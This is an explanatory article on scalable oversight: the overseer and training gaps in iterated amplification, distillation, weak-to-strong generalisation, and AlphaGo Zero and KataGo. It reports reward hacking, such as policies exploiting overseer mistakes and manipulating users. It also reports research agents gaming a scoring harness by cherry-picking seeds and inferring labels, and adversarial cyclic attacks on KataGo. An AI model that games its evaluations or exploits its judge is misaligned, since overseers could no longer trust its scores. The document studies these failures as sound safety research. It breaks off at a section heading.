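# Gaps between an amplified overseer and the model trained from it

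## Ideal judge, amplified overseer and trained model

AI models learn much of their behaviour from human judgement. People write example answers for a model to copy, or they rate its answers and a training algorithm adjusts the model towards higher ratings. Both methods need someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one, but for some tasks nobody can. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. A person could wait several years to see how the economy did under a policy, but a model would learn very slowly from such feedback.

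One response is to strengthen the judge. A person can have AI assistants that look things up and answer subquestions, or a second model that argues against the answer under review. A trusted model can also judge in the person's place, with extra time to reason. A judge strengthened in any of these ways is an *amplified overseer*. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah and colleagues (2025) aim for feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for its output.

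Users of the finished product usually interact with a *trained model*, which learned from the amplified overseer's answers or scores, rather than with the overseer itself. An *ideal judge* makes no mistakes, and its verdicts define the intended behaviour. The *overseer gap* is the difference between the ideal judge and the amplified overseer that developers build. The *training gap* is the difference between that overseer and the trained model. Closing the overseer gap does not by itself narrow the training gap.

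The training gap has received less attention in iterated amplification, a research programme that alternates between strengthening an overseer and training a model on the result. The programme concentrated on strengthening the overseer, partly because training a model from it looked closer to ordinary machine learning (Chi, 2020, *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*).

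### Approval as a definition

Nobody has a formula for a helpful or honest answer, but a judge lets us define these words indirectly. A helpful answer, for example, is one the judge would approve of after enough thought. If someone asks for the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, a person has to decide which facts count as risks and which risks are larger. Christiano and colleagues argue that no external measure of a good answer exists for questions like this. The standard is implicit in how a person combines the answers to subquestions, and combining them usually requires value judgements as well as facts.

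An unaided person's approval makes a poor definition because people approve of persuasive wrong answers, so the judge in the definition needs far more time and help than any real person has. Paul Christiano proposed such an idealised judge under the name HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Chi explains it with a woman named Rosa, who faces a question too hard to answer within her memory and lifetime. Rosa can hand parts of the question to copies of herself, each copy can divide its part among further copies, and so on without limit. Copies at the bottom answer questions small enough to answer directly, and each copy above them combines the answers it receives and passes the result up. HCH is the answer Rosa receives once adding more copies would no longer change it.

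Nobody can run this, because if every copy consults ten others, the tenth level below Rosa already holds ten billion copies. The definition also requires that Rosa not simply pass her question along unchanged. If every copy did that, no answer would ever come back.

There is a separate dispute about whether HCH is an ideal judge. Some tasks may not divide into parts, and Chi compares them to pregnancy, which nine people cannot complete in a month. Chi also reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of Christiano's approach. He argues that if HCH is much more intelligent than Rosa, the extra intelligence must come from the interaction between copies. An interaction powerful enough to do that might also produce a system that does not accept human correction, even if each copy does. Both objections concern the overseer gap, and the training gap arises whichever judge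 one takes as ideal.

### What a real overseer costs

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built an amplified overseer for the narrow job of deciding whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. High-quality human raters supplied reference labels for 1,918 sentences. An AI checker with a search engine matched the labels on 87.7% of the sentences, and individual people matched them on 75.1%. The researchers then sent people only the 280 sentences on which the AI checker was least confident. They showed them the checker's search results and evidence, hid its verdict, and took a majority vote. The combined system matched 91.3% of the labels.

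If the reference labels stand in for the ideal judge, the remaining 8.7% is the overseer gap. The gap also changed as the raters gained practice. The evidence stopped helping them, and forms of assistance that pushed them harder towards a verdict began to do harm.

To judge each sentence, the AI checker drew 50 samples. People working without assistance rated about 25 sentences an hour, and the experimenters used an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, so each sentence took roughly 13 minutes of human work. That is acceptable for an audit or for producing training data, but impractical for running a chatbot. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018) describes the same trade-off for a personal assistant: a human with many copies of a model makes much better decisions than one copy alone, but uses much more time and resources. Developers therefore use the overseer during training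 and deploy a model that needs fewer resources afterwards. Training such a model to reproduce the outputs of a more resource-intensive system is called *distillation*.

### Copying and reward

To train by copying, developers collect the overseer's answers and adjust the model until it predicts them. This is attractive for safety because a perfect copy of a trustworthy overseer never does anything the overseer would not do. But the copy is usually imperfect, and its safety then depends heavily on what counts as "close" to the overseer.

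Christiano's *Against mimicry* gives an example in which a human stacks blocks successfully in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and knocks over the pile in the other 5%. A robot that imitates the human needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but can knock over the pile just as the human does. Its behaviour never matches the human's if it stacks slowly, but matches 5% of the time if it always knocks over the pile. An algorithm that maximises the chance of a match therefore produces a robot that knocks over the pile in every trial. Other natural measures of closeness, such as how hard it is for an observer to tell the robot from the human, give the same result. The human wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, even though the human never does so.

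A model trained to copy an amplified overseer is prone to approximation errors. These errors are likely to get worse as the overseer gets stronger, because an overseer made of many helpers may do things that no model of the intended size can reproduce.

A model trained by reward does not need to match the overseer. The overseer scores the model's outputs, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model (called the *policy* in this setting) towards higher scores. Because an overseer can often recognise a good answer that it could not have written, the policy may become better at the task than the overseer. In comments on Chi's summary, Christiano calls maximising the overseer's approval his preferred approach to distillation.

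Reward is subject to Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A score may track quality well over the answers people ordinarily see, but optimisation favours any answer that scores highly, including those where the score no longer tracks quality. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction. It may be a decent proxy for long-term benefit to society, but an agent that maximises it could keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Cotra warns that even when a proxy is almost right, the behaviour that maximises it could be disastrous.

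A single scoring error can be enough to make a trained policy give a bad answer. Suppose a policy can give any of 1,000 answers to a question. The overseer scores 999 of them correctly, none above 8 out of 10, but gives a 10 to one worthless answer that deserves a 1. The overseer's average error across all the answers is less than a hundredth of a point. A model trained to copy the overseer's own answers will probably never produce the worthless one, since the overseer does not write answers like that. But a policy optimised enough against the overseer's scores will settle on it, because it has the highest score.

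### How the two gaps combine

When the judge, the overseer and the model all answer with a number, simple algebra relates the gaps. Let $t_0$ be the ideal judge's score for some essay, $t$ the amplified overseer's score and $s$ the trained model's. The model's total error $t_0 - s$ is the sum of $t_0 - t$ and $t - s$, and squaring gives

$$(t_0 - s)^2 = (t_0 - t)^2 + (t - s)^2 + 2(t_0 - t)(t - s).$$

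If the ideal judge gives a score of 10, the overseer 9 and the model 7, the model's squared error is 9 = 1 + 4 + 4. The two squared gaps add up to only 5. The other 4 is the cross term, which is positive because both errors lower the score. If the scores are 10, 9 and 10 instead, the squared error is 0 = 1 + 1 − 2. The model gets the right answer in this case because its error in copying the overseer cancels the overseer's own error.

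If the overseer is ideal, $t$ equals $t_0$ and only the training gap remains. If training copies the overseer perfectly, $s$ equals $t$ and the model's error is exactly the overseer's.

A lucky cancellation on one essay means little, but under some conditions cancellation happens systematically. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. With ordinary training, the strong model often agreed with its supervisor more frequently than the supervisor was right, which is possible only if it copied some mistakes. The researchers then added a training term that encouraged confident predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor. Agreement fell, mainly because the strong model copied fewer mistakes. In a few settings, the strong model was closer to the truth than to its training labels.

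Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, prove a bound for cases like this, extending a result of Charikar and colleagues for squared error. They assume that the student model can represent the truth, and that the functions it can learn form a convex set, so that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. For a student that fits the overseer as closely as its set allows, the squared-error version of the bound is

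$$\mathbb{E}(t_0 - s)^2 \le \mathbb{E}(t_0 - t)^2 - \mathbb{E}(t - s)^2,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over inputs. Under these conditions every bit of disagreement with the overseer is an improvement. The student is the nearest point to the overseer inside a region that contains the truth, and moving to the nearest point of a convex region brings one closer to everything in it. Scores of 10, 9 and 10 meet the bound exactly. Scores of 10, 9 and 7 break it badly (9 against 1 − 4), so a student that behaved like that on average could not have satisfied the assumptions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops the convexity assumption and gets a similar relation with an explicit leftover term; the student beats its teacher whenever that term is small enough.

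This is not a safe assumption for amplified overseers. The bound in Mulgund and Pabbaraju requires a student that can represent the truth, and the experiments of Burns and colleagues used students stronger than their supervisors. An amplified overseer is normally more capable than the model trained from it, which takes less compute to run. The model may be unable to represent the right answer, in which case its disagreements with the overseer could just as well be errors.

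Developers also cannot detect an overseer's mistakes by checking how well the model copies it. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, study this with three small neural networks representing the truth, the teacher and the student. The truth depends on a hidden factor that the teacher lacks. Hara and Hino prove that strengthening this factor raises the student's error against the truth but does not change its learning or its copying error. The opposite failure occurs when the teacher is adequate but the student is too small to copy it. In their calculations, the smallest student had a copying error of about 0.34 against the most complex teacher, compared with about 0.09 for large students. Either failure may be present when a training curve has levelled off. A bigger student helps only when the student was too small, and correcting a teacher's blind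 spot requires a better teacher.

In reward training, the overseer's error depends on which outputs the policy produces. In the toy case above, the overseer's average error was tiny across all 1,000 answers but rose to nine points once the policy had converged on the worthless one.

### Routes to a gap, and two ways to measure it

A trained model can end up worse than a good overseer in three ways. First, it may copy the overseer imperfectly because it lacks capacity or suitable examples. Second, if each trained model helps form the next overseer, small errors may build up from round to round. Chi notes that a round is worthwhile only if amplification adds more ability than distillation loses. Third, a policy trained on reward may learn to exploit the overseer's mistakes.

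How serious a gap looks depends on whether one measures average or worst-case error. Chi separates random failures from inputs that reliably cause failure. An image classifier may label 99% of pictures correctly and still mislabel certain easy-looking pictures with great confidence, for reasons nobody can see. Suppose a model fails at random on 1% of questions. Three copies that fail independently and decide by majority vote would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. But if an input makes every copy fail, the vote on that input will always be wrong, however many copies there are. A test on ordinary questions gives a fair estimate of the average error, but it can miss such an input, which an adversary or an optimiser may still find.

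## The first iterated amplification experiment

In 2018 Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on puzzles with known answers, so they could compare the trained model's answers with the correct ones as well as with its overseer's.

The method starts with an expert, H, who would normally be a person, and a model, X, that learns to answer questions. When H faces a hard question, H asks copies of X smaller questions and combines their replies into an answer. H and the copies of X together form the amplified overseer, written Amplify(X) in the paper. X then learns to give Amplify(X)'s answer in one step, without asking the smaller questions.

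One of the puzzles uses a permutation, a rule that sends each item in a set to a new position. For example, to find where item 5 ends up after 12 applications of the rule, H first asks X where it ends up after six. If X replies "41", H asks where item 41 ends up after six more and returns X's second reply as the answer.

At first X answers at random, so its help is useless. But H can answer the easiest questions alone, and X learns to answer those by copying H. H can then use X's answers to solve slightly harder questions, which X learns next. The overseer remains slightly more capable than X throughout training.

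### Two copies to get right

A person could not supply every training example, so the method adds a second model, H′, which learns to predict H's decisions. These are the subquestions H asks and the final answer H gives after seeing the replies. Training runs four processes in parallel:

1. H answers sampled questions with X's help, and the system stores a transcript of each. A transcript holds the question, every subquestion and reply, and the final answer.
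2. H′ trains on the transcripts to predict what H did.
3. H′ and X together answer many more sampled questions, and the system stores each question with its final answer.
4. X trains to predict those final answers.

H′ and X therefore both have to be accurate copies. If H′ copies H poorly, the overseer that produces X's training targets is worse than intended, which widens the overseer gap. If X copies that overseer poorly, the training gap widens.

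The training targets for both X and H′ also change during training. X learns from an overseer that contains X, so the overseer's answers change whenever X improves. H′ has to predict how H responds to X's replies, which begin as nonsense and gradually become reliable, so it needs new transcripts throughout training. To stabilize training, the researchers generated targets with a running average of X over about 1,000 training batches instead of the latest version.

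### Five puzzles and a program as the expert

There were five tasks:

- find where a permutation of 64 items sends an item after up to 63 applications;
- find the value of a variable in a list of 64 definitions, many of which refer to other variables;
- add up a function's values over all six-digit binary strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*;
- find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links;
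- find the root of the tree that contains a given point, in a forest of 64 points.

The researchers wrote a program to play H instead of using a person. The program broke each question down by fixed rules and could look up basic facts, such as where a permutation sends one item when applied once. When X's replies were inconsistent or inconclusive, it returned a question mark instead of guessing.

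To find the first step on a route, the program for the network task asked X that same question. It then got a second candidate, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour, and used X's distance estimates to choose between the two. HCH forbids passing a question along unchanged, but here the comparison could improve on X's first guess, and a random neighbour was always available as a fallback.

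For comparison, the researchers trained models directly on the true answers. Models trained with iterated amplification learned all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown. They needed about twice as much computation per question, because producing each target took between three and ten calls to both X and H′.

Iterated amplification needed much less from the expert than training on true answers did. Training on true answers took tens of millions of examples, while iterated amplification called the decomposition program between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the task. X still trained on at least 100,000 batches of 50 puzzles per run, with many questions per puzzle, but H′ and X produced the targets for those questions. The low number of calls therefore depends on H′ being easy to train, and the expert here was a program with fixed rules, which is about as easy to predict as an expert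 can be.

An appendix compares the accuracy of X and its overseer on the permutation task, grouping questions by how many times they have to be split. X was always less accurate than the overseer it was copying. On squares and cubes, the overseer soon reached perfect accuracy because it could answer those without X. At each further level, the overseer was slightly less accurate than X was one level below, because it needed several correct replies from X. If X is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, an overseer that needs two replies receives two correct ones about 98% of the time. These errors can build up over rounds.

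### What the puzzles left out

A person's way of breaking down a problem is much messier than the program's. Christiano and colleagues sketch how someone might compare two designs for a public transit system by considering usefulness, costs and risks, dividing each of these further, and then deciding how much weight each deserves. H′ would have to learn those value judgements too. The researchers expected realistic tasks to need many more transcripts, and perhaps a high-quality language model as H′. They argued that a model should still need less training to break a problem down than to solve it, because breaking it down is easier. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it with human decisions.

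The experiment did not test training by reward either. X learned only by predicting the overseer's answers, although the researchers suspected that many important applications would instead train X to maximise a reward derived from the overseer. The results therefore provide no evidence about whether a model would learn to exploit the overseer's mistakes.

In a further simplification, Christiano and colleagues set the mix of questions by hand. X has to practise the subquestions that H will ask as well as the questions people care about, or its help will be poor. For the permutation task, the researchers first picked a range for the number of applications (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 or 32–63), each with equal probability, so squares and cubes made up a fifth of the questions. Drawing numbers evenly from 2 to 63 would have cut that share to about 3%, even though the answers to all the harder questions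 depend on squares and cubes.

With real tasks, a designer would have to work out which subquestions people will ask and how often X should see each kind. The mix also affects how a model divides its limited capacity between skills. Since the test questions were of the same kinds as the training questions, the results do not show how X would handle unfamiliar kinds.

### A different route to the same answers

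The tree of subquestions exists only while the system is producing training data. The finished X answers in a single step, and nothing in training requires its internal computation to follow the tree. X also processes every fact in the puzzle, while H and H′ see only small parts, so X can learn shortcuts that depend on the whole puzzle.

Christiano and colleagues considered this flexibility important because solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But it also makes the system harder to check. A person can look for a bad step in the overseer's transcript, but the transcript shows where a training target came from, not how X reaches its answer.

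Language models trained on a teacher's written reasoning also diverge from the teacher. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a smaller coding agent trained on recordings of Claude's work. The student used all of Claude's types of action, but most of its tool signatures, which are patterns in how an agent uses its tools, were different. It shared 20.4% of Claude's signatures in successful attempts and 19.3% in failed ones, so resembling the teacher more closely on this measure made little difference to whether the student succeeded.

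Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found something similar in mathematics. How closely students' written reasoning matched their teachers' had almost no correlation with performance. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.01. The measure counts shared wording and could miss the same argument in different words, but a second measure, based on similarity of meaning, gave nearly the same ranking.

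### How closely students copy their teachers

A student can match its teacher's accuracy and still give different answers, because the two may be wrong on different questions. Researchers call agreement with the teacher *fidelity*. It can be misleading, because two accurate models will often agree even if neither learned from the other. For example, if one model is right on 95% of questions and another on 75%, they must agree on at least 70%.

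In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave some students the same design as their teachers, so that they would have the best chance of matching them. When the networks were small and read handwritten digits, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. When the networks were larger and sorted photographs into 100 categories, agreement stayed far below 99%, even after the researchers added more training images.

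The student was the same size as its teacher, so it was not too small to match it. Stanton and colleagues point to two other causes. The training images may not determine how the teacher behaves on other images, so a student can match the teacher on the training images and still differ elsewhere. The training algorithm may also fail to find a close match even on the training images, which they identify as a key reason for the poor fidelity. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a later study on small datasets, also reports that agreement always fell short of 100%.

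Ramesh and colleagues also found that, in language models, closer agreement with the teacher did not reliably go with better performance. They trained students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 19 tasks. Distillation raised the smallest Qwen student's mathematics score by 10.4%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter student's score by only 0.2%. Agreement with the teacher reached 94.5% on one set of simple arithmetic problems.

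A student can also score well on ordinary tests while losing other qualities of its teacher. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) note that a student may predict text about as well as its teacher but differ substantially in truthfulness or ethical judgement. They suggest that the training text may contain too few examples of these behaviours, so a small student uses its capacity on more common patterns. The 2018 experiment had the same coverage problem.

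The researchers repaired several distilled models without access to the original training data. The GPT-2 students improved by 5.3% to 8.6% on the researchers' measure of ethical judgement, while their ability to predict text worsened by at most 1.6%. The students were small and mostly old, with 120 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The repairs show that developers can improve such behaviour after distillation, but not that thin coverage caused the problem.

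### The capacity gap

A student may also be too weak to learn well from its teacher, so a stronger teacher can produce a worse student than a weaker teacher does. This finding is called the *capacity gap*. Ramesh and colleagues, for example, got their best results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student with a 7-billion-parameter teacher rather than the 14-billion-parameter one.

One remedy is to train the student with a series of increasingly strong teachers, as in *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026). Iterated amplification does something similar by design, because its overseer contains the current X and so starts close to X's level.

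In 2026 researchers disagreed over how much the gap matters in practice. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) argued in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* that earlier experiments did not reflect the choices developers face. Those experiments trained students on teachers' written reasoning, but used only problems that both candidate teachers had solved. This removed one of the stronger teacher's main advantages, its ability to supply correct solutions to more problems.

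The earlier experiments also had not compared the students with their own scores before distillation. Kajitsuka and colleagues added that comparison on five mathematics benchmarks and found that distillation had made most of the students worse, so the earlier experiments had mostly measured which teacher lowered its students' scores less.

They then picked 15 reasoning tasks on which teachers were more than 30 percentage points ahead of students on average, and used every problem a teacher solved to train its students. In a comparison of teachers with 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation consistently helped on 11 tasks. The capacity gap appeared on eight of those, where the smaller teacher was better for the smallest students but this advantage disappeared as student size increased. In a second comparison, between teachers that wrote short and long reasoning, the gap appeared on two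 of ten tasks. When one teacher scored much higher than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's.

Kajitsuka and colleagues conclude that the gap does not consistently dominate, but eight of 11 tasks is still a lot, and most of the results come from single runs on small test sets. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the gap is common but usually does less harm than choosing a much weaker teacher. But the stronger teachers helped mainly by solving more problems, not by explaining them better.

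*TeacherGRPO* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the gap as a serious obstacle and calls it the "Gap Curse". The 3-billion-parameter Qwen teacher averaged 67.9% on four reasoning benchmarks, and the 0.5-billion-parameter student averaged 33.1%. Ordinary distillation raised the student's average to 39.2%, closing less than a fifth of the gap.

They then adjusted the teacher to suit the student, using reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that was correct, concise and close to what the student might have written. A student trained from the adjusted teacher reached 45.5%. Training the teacher to imitate the student was simpler but risky. In a pilot test it helped at first, but the teacher's accuracy later fell from 59.2% to 43.8%, and its students also got worse.

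These results are compatible because Kajitsuka and colleagues asked which of two fixed teachers to use, while Lei and colleagues asked whether one teacher could be made easier to learn from. Lei and colleagues' approach might narrow the training gap for an amplified overseer, but the pilot test shows that it can also damage the overseer. Even in the successful case, the adjusted teacher was still 24 points ahead of its student.

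### Students that beat their teachers

In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a strong student learns from a weaker teacher and outperforms it. The idea comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which Burns and colleagues used small models in place of people to study whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves.

They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

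$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}.$$

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on true labels. The PGR is 0.5 if the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%.

Students nearly always beat their teachers, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, median PGR was about 0.25, and adding the confidence term raised it to nearly 0.8. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size.

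Results were worst for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, where PGR was usually about 0.1. This is discouraging for training against a learned judge, because models that make these predictions supply the reward in ordinary training from human feedback.

These gains depend on the student copying its teacher imperfectly. Burns and colleagues expect that a student trained in the ordinary way on unlimited data would reproduce its teacher exactly and have a PGR of zero. Some of their students improved at first, then got worse as they began to fit the teacher's mistakes. On language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the true labels.

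There are several explanations for why imperfect copying can help the student. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the gains to complementary knowledge, which the student already has and its teacher lacks. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses simple linear models in which teacher and student are equally powerful. In these models, a limited number of training examples can be enough to produce the gains, because the student then cannot reproduce the teacher exactly.

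Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show that in a simple type of neural network, the student's error can at best scale as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. They also identify conditions under which the student does not improve on its teacher.

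The experiments may make the problem look easier than it will be with stronger models. Burns and colleagues note that their students had already been trained on large amounts of human-level work, so the knowledge was there to elicit. A superhuman model's knowledge might be harder to elicit. Such a model would probably also be very good at predicting what people would say, so it could copy human errors more easily than these students copied a small model's errors. *Trust Functions* (2026) adds that confident errors in weak labels can badly disrupt a student's learning when the questions change.

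Later work improved greatly on the original methods, at least on small models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of nine Claude agents then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

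The agents could submit as many predictions for scoring as they liked. Some abused this by trying many random starting points and keeping whichever happened to score best, or by working out correct labels from changes in the score. The researchers therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new datasets. The best one worked on both mathematics and code, and the other only on mathematics. When they applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the model's score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they did not draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough.

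Other follow-ups change what the student learns from its teacher. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, started with a student that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Its teacher was smaller and scored 51.3%, even after reinforcement learning had greatly improved it. Training the student to copy this teacher lowered the student's score to about 50%.

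The researchers then transferred only what reinforcement learning had changed in the teacher. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_T$ are the probabilities that the teacher gives an answer $y$ before and after that training, the student's reward is

$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_T(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

The reward is positive for answers that became more likely and negative for those that became less likely. A penalty keeps the student close to its starting point, so it retains its own abilities while shifting in the direction the teacher moved. The student reached 63.1%. However, the teacher was originally trained with verifiable rewards, so the signal this method passed on came from correct answers rather than a fallible judge.

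Copying a weaker teacher does not always harm the student. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), ordinary copying on mathematics problems raised a student's score on a graduate-level science test from 38.9% to 54.4%, above its small teacher's 51.8%. The student's score on an instruction-following test fell from 26.3% to 25.9%, too small a change to mean much.

A weak model can also comment on a stronger model's answers instead of supplying its own. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, read a weak model's criticism and then revised its answer. It had 16 attempts at each question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. On the science test, criticism raised the share of questions solved from 83.8% to 90.4%, but the share was 83.3% when the criticism was selected because it had previously misled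 the model.

On a test of following instructions, criticism raised the share of tasks solved from 77.8% to 90.8%, but misleading criticism raised it to 88.0%, so much of the gain may have come from the chance to revise. The researchers then trained the strong model on revisions prompted by useful criticism. They counted criticism as useful if the revised answer was correct, so this version of the method needs tasks with checkable answers.

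## Go programs trained to copy their own search

The board game Go provides the clearest measurement of a training gap. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, capturing stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board wins. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game from its rules alone. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains that the program's neural network learned by copying a stronger player, which was the same network combined with a search through possible continuations. The network with search is the amplified overseer here, and the network without search is the trained model.

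### How the network learns from search

For any position, the network gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. The estimate, called the value, runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program searches from the current position with 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a new position, which the network then evaluates.
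2. The program plays a move, favouring those that the search tried most often. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
3. The network trains to predict the search's choices and the winner.
4. The updated network guides the search in later games.

At each point in a simulation, the program follows the move $a$ with the highest total of

$$Q(a) + U(a), \qquad U(a) \propto \frac{P(a)}{1 + N(a)}.$$

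$P(a)$ is the probability the network first gave move $a$, $N(a)$ is how many times the search has tried it, and $Q(a)$ is the average value of the positions it led to. The search therefore begins with moves the network rated as probable and shifts towards moves that lead to good positions. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 50% and move B only 5%. If A leads to bad positions, the search may use 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on B. The training target for B is then 75%, and training raises the network's probability for B from 5% towards that target.

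If $p$ stands for the network's move probabilities, $\pi$ for the search's, $v$ for the predicted value and $z$ for the actual result (1 or −1), training minimises

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a,$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. The second penalises the network for giving low probabilities to moves the search favoured.

Each new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far, with both using search. The new version replaced the earlier one in generating training games only if it won more than 55% of those 400 games.

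After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Unlike a collection of human games, the search that AlphaGo Zero learned from got stronger whenever the network did.

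In this kind of loop, which researchers call *expert iteration*, an apprentice network copies an expert built from search, and the improved apprentice then makes the expert stronger. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, used it for other games as well.

### A gap of 2,130 points

Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and measured how well it played with and without search. They used Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the results of their games. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, compared with 3,055 for the raw network, which played its most probable move without searching.

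In the standard Elo formula, a player rated $D$ points below an opponent has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}.$$

A player rated 200 points below its opponent wins about a quarter of their games, and one rated 2,130 points below wins about one in 200,000. The second figure is an extrapolation, so its exact value means little, but the raw network would practically never win.

The raw network was still a good Go player. Its rating was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan's, which had beaten the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors. The raw network's expected score against AlphaGo Fan was about 37%.

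The test conditions account for some of the gap. The network trained on searches that took about 0.4 seconds, while the player rated 5,185 searched for five seconds. According to the training site of KataGo, a later open-source program that learns in much the same way, each doubling of speed may be worth around 150 to 250 points. If that also held for AlphaGo Zero, the extra time would explain roughly 550 to 900 points. The remaining gap would be at least 1,200 points, so the raw network would win about one game in 1,000 at best.

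More training does not close the gap, because a better network also makes the search better. Even if the network copied the current search perfectly, a new search guided by that network would look further ahead and usually play better again. The two would match only if searching no longer changed the network's choices. In a game as complex as Go, that would require the network to find in a single pass what the search finds by running the network hundreds of times.

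KataGo's later history fits this explanation. By 2022 its networks had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated that the strongest network then available was comparable, without search, to one of Europe's top 100 players. They judged it much stronger than the best humans when it used 4,096 *visits* per move, a measure of how much the program searches.

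Go programs avoid this loss by continuing to search when they play. Developers who train a model to replace an expensive overseer at least partly give up that option.

### Beating KataGo with a weak player

Elo ratings measure how well a program does against ordinary opponents. Wang and colleagues looked for KataGo's worst case by training an opponent solely to beat it. They kept KataGo fixed and trained the opponent on the opponent's moves in games between the two. The opponent could query KataGo's network on any position and used it during search to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not see the network's weights.

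The first opponent needed 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. When the researchers added a rule against such passes, the opponent lost all 1,000 games.

They then trained a new opponent against the patched program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The new opponent led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured it. Researchers call this a *cyclic attack*. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

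The patched network, playing without search, lost all 1,048 games to the cyclic attack. Against the unpatched program, the attack won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits per move, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits is impractical for most purposes because a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker was otherwise a weak player and lost to human amateurs.

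One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the opponent's games, then used it without a computer's help. The researcher won more than 90% of online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. In ordinary play, the best humans need a handicap to beat KataGo. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favour.

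### Why more search did not remove the blind spot

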